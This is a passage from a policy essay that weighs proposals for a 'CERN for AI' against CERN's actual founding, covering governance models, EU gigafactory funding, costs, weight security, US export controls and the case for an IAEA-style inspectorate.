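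Brundage cares more about the order of the steps than about most of the details. If the partners pooled their knowledge of how to make AI more capable before putting security in place, someone would probably steal the result, so they would start with secure chips and data centres. According to Brundage, no data centre is yet both large and secure, so governments and companies would have to design and pay for one. The aim is that nobody could remove a model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, without a visible series of decisions involving many people. Each staff member might also know only some of the project's technical secrets, to limit what a defector could take to a rival.

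The next step is safety research. Companies would attack one another's models to find weaknesses, a job they now mostly leave to their own staff and outside contractors. Outside scientists would get controlled access to study the inner workings of the most advanced models. The partners would also agree on tests and on how much risk to accept. Brundage asks, for example, whether a one-in-a-million chance of catastrophe would be acceptable in exchange for the next level of capability, and wants governments and the public to help answer.

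Only then would the partners combine their chips, engineers and technical secrets to scale up one or a few AI systems, pausing for tests. Brundage calls this the most dangerous step. In the last step, the project would distribute what it had built. It could apply its best AI directly to problems in medicine or energy, offer remote access to it, install weaker models in secure data centres around the world, and publish some models outright.

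Brundage suggests starting with small steps that depend on what others do. One company might commit 1 per cent of its computing power, a second might match it, and the first might then go to 3 per cent. Obligations could also take effect only once enough parties had signed. CERN's founders used such a threshold in both the 1952 agreement and the Convention, though Brundage doesn't mention it.

Brundage takes from CERN the idea that many parties can govern a single facility. Concentrating AI in one project could also concentrate power, so the plan shares decisions among many parties, requires wider approval for the most serious ones, and perhaps chooses some decision-makers by lot. Brundage wants the United States to lead and thinks China's involvement cannot be put off for long, but concedes that there is little or no trust between them. The project is civilian by definition, yet Brundage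 wonders whether it should allow defensive military work. Brundage also leaves open who would profit from the inventions.

### A European blueprint

The Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, has designed a narrower and more European institution. Its staff and Brundage commented on each other's drafts, but they disagree about who should start. *Building CERN for AI* (Petropoulos, Pataki and colleagues, 2025) proposes an institution that would pioneer "trustworthy" general-purpose AI and make Europe richer and more secure. It estimates the cost at €30–35 billion for the first three years, including about €25 billion for data centres. The Parliament Magazine's *Why EU's AI development needs a CERN moment* compares the total to a third of the budget of Horizon Europe, the EU's seven-year research programme.

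The research would cover the basic science of reliable AI, applications, hardware and the scaling of promising methods. At least a quarter of the computing power and staff budget would be reserved for the basic science, because money might otherwise shift towards quick results. The Centre for Future Generations' *Why the Commission must think bigger on CERN for AI* raises the same worry. It says the institute could train models like those already on the market, but that this must not displace the main goal.

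Petropoulos and colleagues borrow most of the internal structure from ARPA, the American defence research agency that built the forerunner of the internet, rather than from CERN. Programme directors would have wide freedom to pursue risky ideas for five to seven years, and it would be enough if about one programme in ten reached its goal. Most programmes could work through universities and companies across Europe, but potentially dangerous ones would stay in-house at a secure central site.

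A board of political representatives, one from each member country, would decide strategy and appoint an executive director, who would run daily business without the board's interference. The Commission might have a tie-breaking seat. Votes could depend partly on how much each country had invested, whereas at CERN each state has one vote regardless of how much it pays. Two groups of independent experts would advise the board, one checking that the institution was keeping to its mission and the other advising on whether to scale up or release a model.

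The institution would restrict access to its models more tightly as they became more capable. At first it would publish them for anyone to use. If that became too risky, it would license the weights to approved companies. It would keep the most dangerous models on its own computers, and customers could only send them requests.

Membership would have two tiers. Full members would vote and have access to the sensitive work, while partial members would pay less and have less access. Petropoulos and colleagues compare this to CERN's present system of members, associate members and observers. The founders would be EU states and their close partners, including Britain, Switzerland and Canada. Petropoulos and colleagues also want clear rules for suspending or expelling a member that, for example, passed on technology without permission.

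They argue against copying CERN's legal form, because a treaty organisation would take too long to set up. They prefer a Joint Undertaking, a body that the EU can create under Article 187 of its founding treaty to run research with governments and companies. It can take private money, pay competitive salaries and admit some countries from outside the EU. Their main evidence is EuroHPC, the Joint Undertaking for European supercomputers, which was operating ten months after it was proposed. They also treat it as a warning, because it restricted its own hiring conditions and had only 36 staff by the end of 2023.

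### What the Commission has done under the name

In 2024 Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, promised to propose a European AI Research Council that would pool resources in a way "similar to the approach taken with CERN". *CERN for AI* (Juijn, Pataki and colleagues), an earlier report from the Centre for Future Generations, quoted her words and urged the incoming commissioners to act on them.

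At a summit in Paris in February 2025, von der Leyen announced InvestAI, which was to get €20 billion in EU funding as part of a total of €200 billion from public and private sources. Max Reddel of the Centre for Future Generations called the sum "very promising" in Research Professional News' *‘Cern for AI’ seen as a positive step* (2025), but asked where the facilities would be and how they would be run. Another respondent thought the EU should build on EuroHPC rather than start from scratch.

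EuroHPC did get the job when an EU regulation of early 2026 extended its mandate to AI gigafactories, which are very large data centres for training and running AI models. On 30 July 2026 it invited groups of companies, investors and public bodies to bid to build up to seven of them, according to EuroHPC JU's *The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking launches the AI Gigafactories Call* (2026). Four would have at least 75,000 advanced AI chips each and three at least 100,000, according to Open Future's *The EU has launched a call for tenders for AI Gigafactories* (2026). By comparison, Petropoulos and colleagues estimate that the spending limit for one site in the AI Factories, an older EU programme, would buy about 5,000 chips.

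The EU and its member states would buy computing time from these sites rather than own them, and this guaranteed demand is supposed to attract private investors. Open Future's *The shaky sovereignty bet behind the EU’s AI Gigafactories* (2026) quotes the tender's description of a "predominantly industrial, market-driven model". Agence Europe's *European Commission launches call for tenders to create several AI Gigafactories* reports that eighteen member states have signed a joint procurement agreement with EuroHPC.

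The plan would total €30 billion, with €10 billion to come from the EU and its member states and €20 billion from private investors, according to DW (2026). The EU had committed only about €1 billion when the call opened, and most of the public money depends on the next long-term budget, which starts in 2028. In November, EuroHPC extended the deadline for one part of the call to 4 February 2027 because member states needed time to complete their budget procedures and submit financial commitments, according to EuroHPC JU's *Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia* (2026). The other part closed on 3 December 2026.

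The headline sum is almost exactly what the Centre for Future Generations had asked for, and the legal vehicle is the type it recommended. But the centre wanted a research institution with its own scientists and a mission, whereas the call is for data centres that sell computing time. The Commission has a separate scheme for AI in science, called RAISE. The centre's *RAISE the bar submission* argued that RAISE could help fill a gap in research on trustworthy AI, since by the centre's figures the industry spends only about 2 per cent of its research budget on safety.

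The sharpest objection came from Hoos and Irgens, two directors of CAIRNE, the confederation of AI laboratories formerly called CLAIRE. Their *The European Commission is playing with words* accuses von der Leyen of taking over a popular phrase and changing its meaning. They argue that CERN succeeded because an international treaty gave it legitimacy and stable funding for decades. CERN takes only public money, which keeps it independent of industry, and no single state or body such as the Commission controls it. Each member sends a scientist and a political delegate to its council. CERN also brings people together in one place, and many later take what they have learned back home. CESAER's *Europe needs a pan-European research centre for artificial intelligence* (2026), a notice from an association of technical universities, circulated their argument in February. The gigafactory call came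 later and supports their criticism. Private investors are to provide two-thirds of the money, the sites will be spread over at least seven countries, and the procurement agreement is a contract to buy something rather than a treaty like CERN's.

Their objection also applies to the Centre for Future Generations, which rejected a treaty and welcomed private funding. The choice is between speed and independence. Petropoulos and colleagues fear that AI will have changed by the time parliaments ratify a treaty. Hoos and Irgens are more worried that the Commission or its industrial partners could redirect the institution. CERN's founders avoided the choice by starting work under a provisional agreement while they negotiated the treaty.

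### Which founding?

Most advocates who appeal to CERN's origins are arguing for pooling money. Juijn and colleagues judge that competing in large AI models costs too much for any one European government or company. The Florence resolution set nearly the same condition when it limited UNESCO's help to fields in which one country's effort was "insufficient". This similarity doesn't show that advocates took the argument from the resolution, since Oppenheimer and de Broglie had both argued for sharing costs before Rabi spoke, and anyone with an expensive project and several possible sponsors is likely to make the same argument.

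Advocates cite the brain drain almost as often. Fudzilla's *AI boffins create a European superhub* says ELLIS's founders had reasons similar to those behind CERN, which it describes as an attempt to rebuild European physics and stop its best scientists from leaving for America. Hoos and Irgens give the same account. Juijn and colleagues report that 71 per cent of AI researchers who attended graduate school in Europe go on to work there, while more than 13 per cent leave for the United States. This part of the history is sound, because Amaldi wanted CERN partly to bring Italian physicists home.

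CERN's founding supports the argument for sovereignty less well. Hoos and Irgens write that Europe had to "get a grasp on nuclear physics and atomic technology" or it would never be independent. Kowarski recalled that some politicians did fund CERN because they believed it had to do with atomic power, but the founders deliberately left atomic technology out. CERN made Europe a rival to America in particle physics, with American encouragement, and left atomic energy to individual countries.

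Brundage prefers CERN to the other popular comparison, the Manhattan Project, because CERN suggests global and civilian aims rather than national and military ones. The civilian aim fits the CERN Convention, which rules out work for military requirements. Brundage, like Hoos and Irgens, argues from what CERN became and from the general needs of post-war Europe, and none of them mentions Rabi or Florence.

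### Seifert and the next Amaldis

Konrad Seifert tells the story of the Florence resolution at length in an essay replying to Toby Walsh, a professor of AI in Australia who had criticised the Centre for Future Generations' proposal. Seifert saw the criticism as academics dismissing an idea because of who had it. The essay retells CERN's founding with Amaldi as the hero and concludes, "It is the next Amaldis that will make CERN for AI happen." Seifert labels it "~propaganda" and describes it as a patchwork of inferences from about twenty hours of research.

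Much of Seifert's account is still accurate. De Broglie was absent from the conference where his famous message was read, and he did little for the laboratory afterwards. Bernardini told Rabi about the Italian hopes for an accelerator, and Rabi saw Amaldi shortly before the speech in Florence. Krige's research also supports Seifert on American aims, including that West Germany should have a place and that there should be no reactor. Seifert's admiration for Amaldi for not seeking credit fits Amaldi's refusal to become Director-General.

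Seifert's account goes wrong when it ranks the founders. It says that Amaldi was "the convincing force, not Auger", and that the two of them won over Europe on a grand tour. The participants instead recalled a tour of capitals by de Rose and Perrin, before Florence. Auger held UNESCO's mandate, chose the consultants and, according to Kowarski, insisted on the largest machine possible. Seifert omits de Rougemont, whose meeting in Geneva produced the first $10,000, even though the account's list of sources includes the letter in which Schopper pressed de Rougemont's claim.

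Some of Seifert's bolder claims have no visible support. Seifert suggests that the American defence department helped to draft the resolution, but the State Department is the one known to have authorised it. Seifert also guesses that CERN may have delayed French nuclear weapons by two to ten years. France had its own atomic energy commission and reactor programme throughout, and CERN placed no limits on either. Seifert also makes plain errors, such as crediting Amaldi and his colleagues in Rome with discovering "slow neutrinos" when they had worked on slow neutrons.

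The history supports Seifert least on the point that started the quarrel. Seifert concludes from Amaldi's career that excellence has little to do with journals and conferences, and that hard work, integrity and reaching the right people matter instead. Amaldi had all of these, but he was also one of Italy's leading physicists and a vice-president of the international physics union, and Auger wanted consultants who were eminent as well as helpful. Seifert grants that credentials still help but thinks they matter less now that people can build trust online. That may be true, but Amaldi's example cannot support it because it is a claim about the present.

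## Where does the parallel between CERN and AI hold, and where does it fail?

CERN's founders left out reactors, which every country wanted for its own industry, and kept accelerators, which had no such use and so were easier for governments to share. Frontier AI is more like the reactor, because the same general-purpose model can write software for sale and look for flaws in an enemy's computers. Belfield (2024) writes in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* that governments began to regulate these models largely because they feared that future ones would help people make cyber-weapons and even biological weapons.

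Safety research is the main candidate for a shareable field within AI. Chatham House lists some things that companies may undersupply because everyone benefits from them: benchmarks for testing a model's robustness, tools for auditing it, and datasets for detecting harmful bias. A country loses little if its neighbours have these too. They also meet Kowarski's other condition, that success in the shared field should help the national programmes.

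The boundary is not clear, however. Training models on human feedback began partly as safety research, but it also made chatbots good enough to sell. Testing a model for dangerous abilities means finding out how well it could help someone build a weapon, and governments will not share all of those results.

A safety laboratory would also need access to other people's machines, whereas CERN built its own. According to Chatham House, it would need privileged access to the companies' best models, their training data and details of how they work. The leading companies had promised some researchers access by 2024, but it was unclear how reliable those promises were without a law to enforce them. Some tests may require a copy of the model, which could then leak. Researchers who moved to a new institution might also see less of the companies' internal work than those who stayed.

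Chatham House also gives the best reply, which is that an intergovernmental body might persuade several rivals to open their models to it and then compare them, which no company could do alone. Research into the inner workings of models may not need the latest ones. Older models would then be enough for developing methods, but a laboratory limited to them could not warn anyone that the newest model was dangerous.

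### CERN's attempt at fusion

CERN once tried to enter fusion research, a field with national value. *Fusion divided* (Hof, 2025) reconstructs the episode from the archives. Fusion releases energy by joining light atomic nuclei. Britain, the United States and the Soviet Union had studied it in secret since the early 1950s, mainly for thermonuclear weapons, but in 1958 they released basic findings on controlled fusion, a possible source of electricity. CERN was interested partly because its proton synchrotron was nearing completion, and John Adams, the British accelerator expert building it, worried about keeping senior staff afterwards.

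In May 1958 Adams and Cornelis Bakker, CERN's director-general, helped draw up a plan for a joint study group with Euratom, the new atomic energy community of six continental states. The group could go as far as recommending a new European centre. France and Italy wanted to collaborate because they had fallen behind in fusion, while Britain was ahead and had stayed out of Euratom. On 20 June the states outside Euratom blocked the plan in CERN's council. A week later the council approved a British version in which the group would survey the field but do no research, and Euratom could only send observers. H. L. Verry, who advised the British delegation, admitted privately that others might see this as "sabotage of the French and Italians' interest". On 3 July Britain signed a defence agreement with the United States that restored their nuclear collaboration.

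The study group met three times and did not recommend a joint laboratory. CERN's management decided to stay out of a commercially and strategically important field. By August 1959 Britain had chosen Adams to direct a national fusion laboratory at Culham, near Oxford. The group kept meeting until 1964, and Adams called it "more or less a private club with no offices, no officers and no funds".

Factors other than national rivalry also kept CERN out of fusion research. Nobody knew which type of fusion device would work, so it made sense for several laboratories to try different ones, and CERN's physicists wanted the money for their next accelerators. But Hof considers the British opposition insurmountable. Cockcroft had noted that the United States would welcome CERN's entry into the field, but American approval made no difference. Europe eventually built a shared fusion machine, JET, which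 began operating at Culham in 1983. By then the experiments needed very large equipment, and Britain had joined the European Community and Euratom.

If a member of a CERN for AI had a strong AI company of its own, it would have the same reasons Britain had to prefer a survey to a laboratory. It might still exchange safety findings, since the fusion physicists kept exchanging reports after the plans for a joint centre failed.

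### Companies at the frontier

No company led particle physics in 1950. The Europeans' main rivals were publicly funded American laboratories, which shared even their discovery of strong focusing, and this helped CERN finish its accelerator first. An AI company that made a comparable discovery would have strong reason to keep it from a competitor.

A public institution without the best models would depend on AI companies for information, and Chatham House warns that these companies could come to dominate the institution. It might also struggle to recruit, because researchers like to work with the best systems. CERN, by contrast, drew engineers to Geneva with the promise of the world's largest accelerator.

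The Centre for Future Generations replies that reputation can attract people too. It points to Geoffrey Irving and Paul Christiano, prominent researchers hired by the British and American safety institutes. It also thinks a public institute could quickly overtake the companies in trustworthy AI, because they invest far more in making models capable than in making them safe. Two hires are weak evidence for an institution that would need hundreds, but the second point is a good argument for a laboratory that does what companies neglect rather than one that competes with their products.

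The alternative is to include the AI companies. Belfield proposes a partnership between them, the United States and its allies, with access to advanced chips as the main incentive to join. Governments could also deny large numbers of chips to any developer that rejected oversight. CERN's founders never had to coerce anyone, because nobody was making money from meson research.

### Openness and theft

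CERN has to publish its results or make them generally available, and during the fusion debate Bakker insisted that it remain "a completely open institute". Its members lost nothing by this openness, since the results were of little use to a spy. By contrast, anyone who copies an AI model's weights has the model. RAND, an American research organisation, grades the protection of weights on five levels. When Belfield wrote in 2024, no company had reached the third level, where it could probably stop criminal gangs and disloyal employees from stealing them.

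Brundage wants the fifth level in place before the partners pool anything valuable, but tries to keep the institution open even though the model's weights would be secret. The public would know who could change the system's behaviour and would hear about security failures. Outsiders could criticise the security design, which usually improves it. This is a reasonable division, but a national intelligence agency might have to test the defences regularly, and Brundage concedes that there is a fine line between such help and capture by "the national security state". French Communists called CERN a branch office of the Pentagon even though it had no secrets to guard, and that charge would be much harder to answer if American intelligence officers were testing an AI project's defences.

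### Four years and nine years

The CERN Convention came into force just over four years after the Florence resolution, and CERN's main accelerator started up more than nine years after it. AI develops much faster. In September 2024 Belfield expected government testing to begin in earnest with models such as GPT-5 and Claude 4. By June 2026 Anthropic, which makes Claude, had moved on to Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The Centre for Future Generations calculated in 2024 that a European institution would probably need about 200,000 of Nvidia's most advanced "superchips" to compete with the leading companies by 2026, but at the end of that year EuroHPC is still choosing who will build its gigafactories.

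Computing equipment is quicker to install than an accelerator. Chatham House notes that CERN's present collider took over 10,000 scientists and engineers a decade to build, whereas a data centre consists of identical units that its owners can add in stages. An AI project could also avoid legal delays by starting work before its treaty is in force, as CERN did.

But the delay did CERN little harm, because Brookhaven was no faster and the particles could still be studied in 1959. A slow AI institution could do useful work on questions that outlast any one model, such as how to find out what a model has learned. It could not expect to keep up with the best models, and if the danger from AI is near, its results might come too late.

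### What the two would cost

CERN's first budget, from October 1952, was tiny compared with the sum that Petropoulos and colleagues want for a CERN for AI, even after adjusting for inflation. US prices rose by a factor of about 11.8 between 1952 and 2024, based on the Bureau of Labor Statistics' consumer price index, which averaged 26.5 in 1952 and 313.7 in 2024. A euro was worth about $1.08 in 2024.

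| | CERN | CERN for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate | $27.3 million over 7 years | €30–35 billion over 3 years |
| Per year, at the prices of the time | $3.9 million | €10–11.7 billion |
| Per year, in 2024 dollars | about $46 million | about $10.8–12.6 billion |

On these figures, the AI institution would cost roughly 230 to 270 times as much per year. This ratio exaggerates the burden, because Western Europe's economies are at least five times as large as in 1952 after inflation. Relative to income, the ratio is at most about 50. Consumer prices are also a poor guide to the price of magnets or chips, and the 1952 figure was only an early estimate.

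Other omissions make the AI project look cheaper than it is. CERN's large accelerator served physicists for decades, while AI chips fall behind within a few years, so the institution would have to keep buying new ones. Its budget would also give it less of a lead over competitors. CERN's budget was enough to build the most powerful accelerator in the world, whereas OpenAI alone was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion in new private funding in September 2026 (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*).

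Governments that spend this much also expect a different return. The Centre for Future Generations suggests that participating countries and companies could hold shares and receive dividends from commercial models, whereas CERN had no profits to share among its members. Dividends would help to justify the expense, but they would also bring in the industrial interests that CERN's founders kept out.

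### Washington in 1950 and in 2026

The State Department authorised Rabi's proposal, and Europeans took the speech in Florence as a sign that America would not stand in their way. The signs in 2026 are much less encouraging. On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to stop foreigners from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Froman's *Myths, Fables, and Hard Truths About AI Governance* quotes the ban as covering "any foreign national, whether inside or outside the United States". It applied even to Anthropic's foreign employees. The company could not sort its users by nationality, so it switched the models off for everyone.

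The models were unavailable for 18 days, according to *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026). The government lifted the controls after Anthropic agreed to further safeguards. *Why Washington's AI Export Control Couldn't Hold* (Cody, 2026) argues that the ban was hard to sustain because comparable models remained available elsewhere. Even so, a safety institute in Geneva that relied on American models could lose them overnight. A laboratory in the United States would be no safer, since a similar order could shut out most of its international staff.

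The rules since then are unclear. In October the administration still had not published its framework for advanced models, and *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) lists among the unknowns whether the framework prevents companies from sharing models with foreign governments. At home, the government relies on an accord that six companies signed at the White House on 29 September. Basu describes it as industry self-regulation, with outside evaluators and oversight by independent boards. President Trump has also rejected calls to work with China on AI safety (The Star, 2026).

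Washington does cooperate with allies, but on supply chains. About two dozen countries have joined its Pax Silica initiative, which aims to secure supplies of chips, critical minerals and AI models. By August the State Department had drafted a letter warning 35 partner countries that they could not belong to the American coalition if they also joined a rival organisation that China had launched in July. *US to tell partners they must pick sides in AI race* (2026), a report based on Reuters, describes the draft.

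The contrast with 1950 is smaller than it seems. CERN was also a Western project without the Soviet bloc, and American officials liked it partly because it tied West Germany to its neighbours. A laboratory for American allies would fit current American policy better than a global one. But in 1950 the United States was generous with a field that had no direct military use, and much more guarded about reactors and bombs. It now treats frontier AI as it then treated atomic technology. Any opening for a shared laboratory is therefore more likely to be in research that Washington does not consider strategic.

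### An inspectorate instead

Some campaigners for strict limits on AI argued in 2026 that a CERN for AI is a distraction. They thought merging the leading companies during a pause would make AI safer, but that the companies would never agree to it. Governments might pay for a new laboratory, but its models would be two or three generations behind the best and would do little for safety. The campaigners also argued that a research centre with no power over companies would not change what those companies do. They want a treaty first, with "red lines" that no developer may cross, and then an inspectorate modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which sets nuclear safety standards and checks that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons.

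The argument assumes that AI could cause a catastrophe within months or a few years, and that safety suffers more from a lack of enforcement and political will than from a lack of research. *Charbel-Raphaël's Shortform* makes the second point in a discussion of whether companies should pause: "The bottleneck is political will."

If the first premise is wrong, there is time to build a laboratory as well. The second premise is only partly right. Inspectors can count chips and visit data centres without new science, but they cannot enforce a limit on dangerous behaviour unless someone has found a reliable way to test for it. They would need the benchmarks and auditing tools on Chatham House's list.

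The campaigners also argue that political agreement comes before institutions, and they cite nuclear arms control as a precedent. But the IAEA was founded in 1957, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which made its inspections central to arms control, followed in 1968. A treaty is also not obviously more realistic than a laboratory, since the American refusal to work with China on safety is an obstacle to both. Brundage, in *Iran and the opportunities and limits of an "IAEA for AI"*, accepts that an inspection agency could keep track of the largest data centres, but uses the case of Iran to argue that this would not be enough to prevent international crises over AI.

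Belfield's proposal includes both institutions, like the plan that the Future of Life Institute funded, and would use access to chips to make countries accept inspection. Chips are promising to control because some steps in making them depend on one to three companies worldwide, while each of the sensitive nuclear goods under export control has at least six manufacturers. Belfield's proposal assumes that better AI will continue to need more computing power. Belfield also expects the proposal to take years or decades, which would not reassure anyone who accepts the campaigners' first premise.

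CERN's history gives some support to each side. The idea for CERN grew partly out of the United Nations talks on controlling atomic energy, and CERN did not stop governments from founding the IAEA three years after CERN's treaty came into force. But CERN did nothing to restrain any country's weapons programme. A shared AI laboratory would not restrain AI companies either, unless they joined it or a separate body had the power to inspect them.

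### What carries over

Wright warns that the CERN parallel can give people a false sense that they know how to build an international organisation for AI. But some of CERN's methods, such as sharing expensive equipment, depend very little on physics. A shared computing centre would help researchers whose countries have few advanced chips, even if it did not own the best model in the world.

The small provisional start would also work for AI. The 1952 agreement gave CERN's planners about one million Swiss francs, less than 1 per cent of the laboratory's expected cost. The same share of €30–35 billion would be about €250–290 million. Belfield's joint project would also begin with a pilot, whose results would guide further investment, and would leave agreements with adversaries until last. A pilot of that size could not train a model to rival the leading companies' best, but it could hire a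 first group of researchers, find out what access the companies would grant, and design the secure data centres that Brundage wants before anything else.
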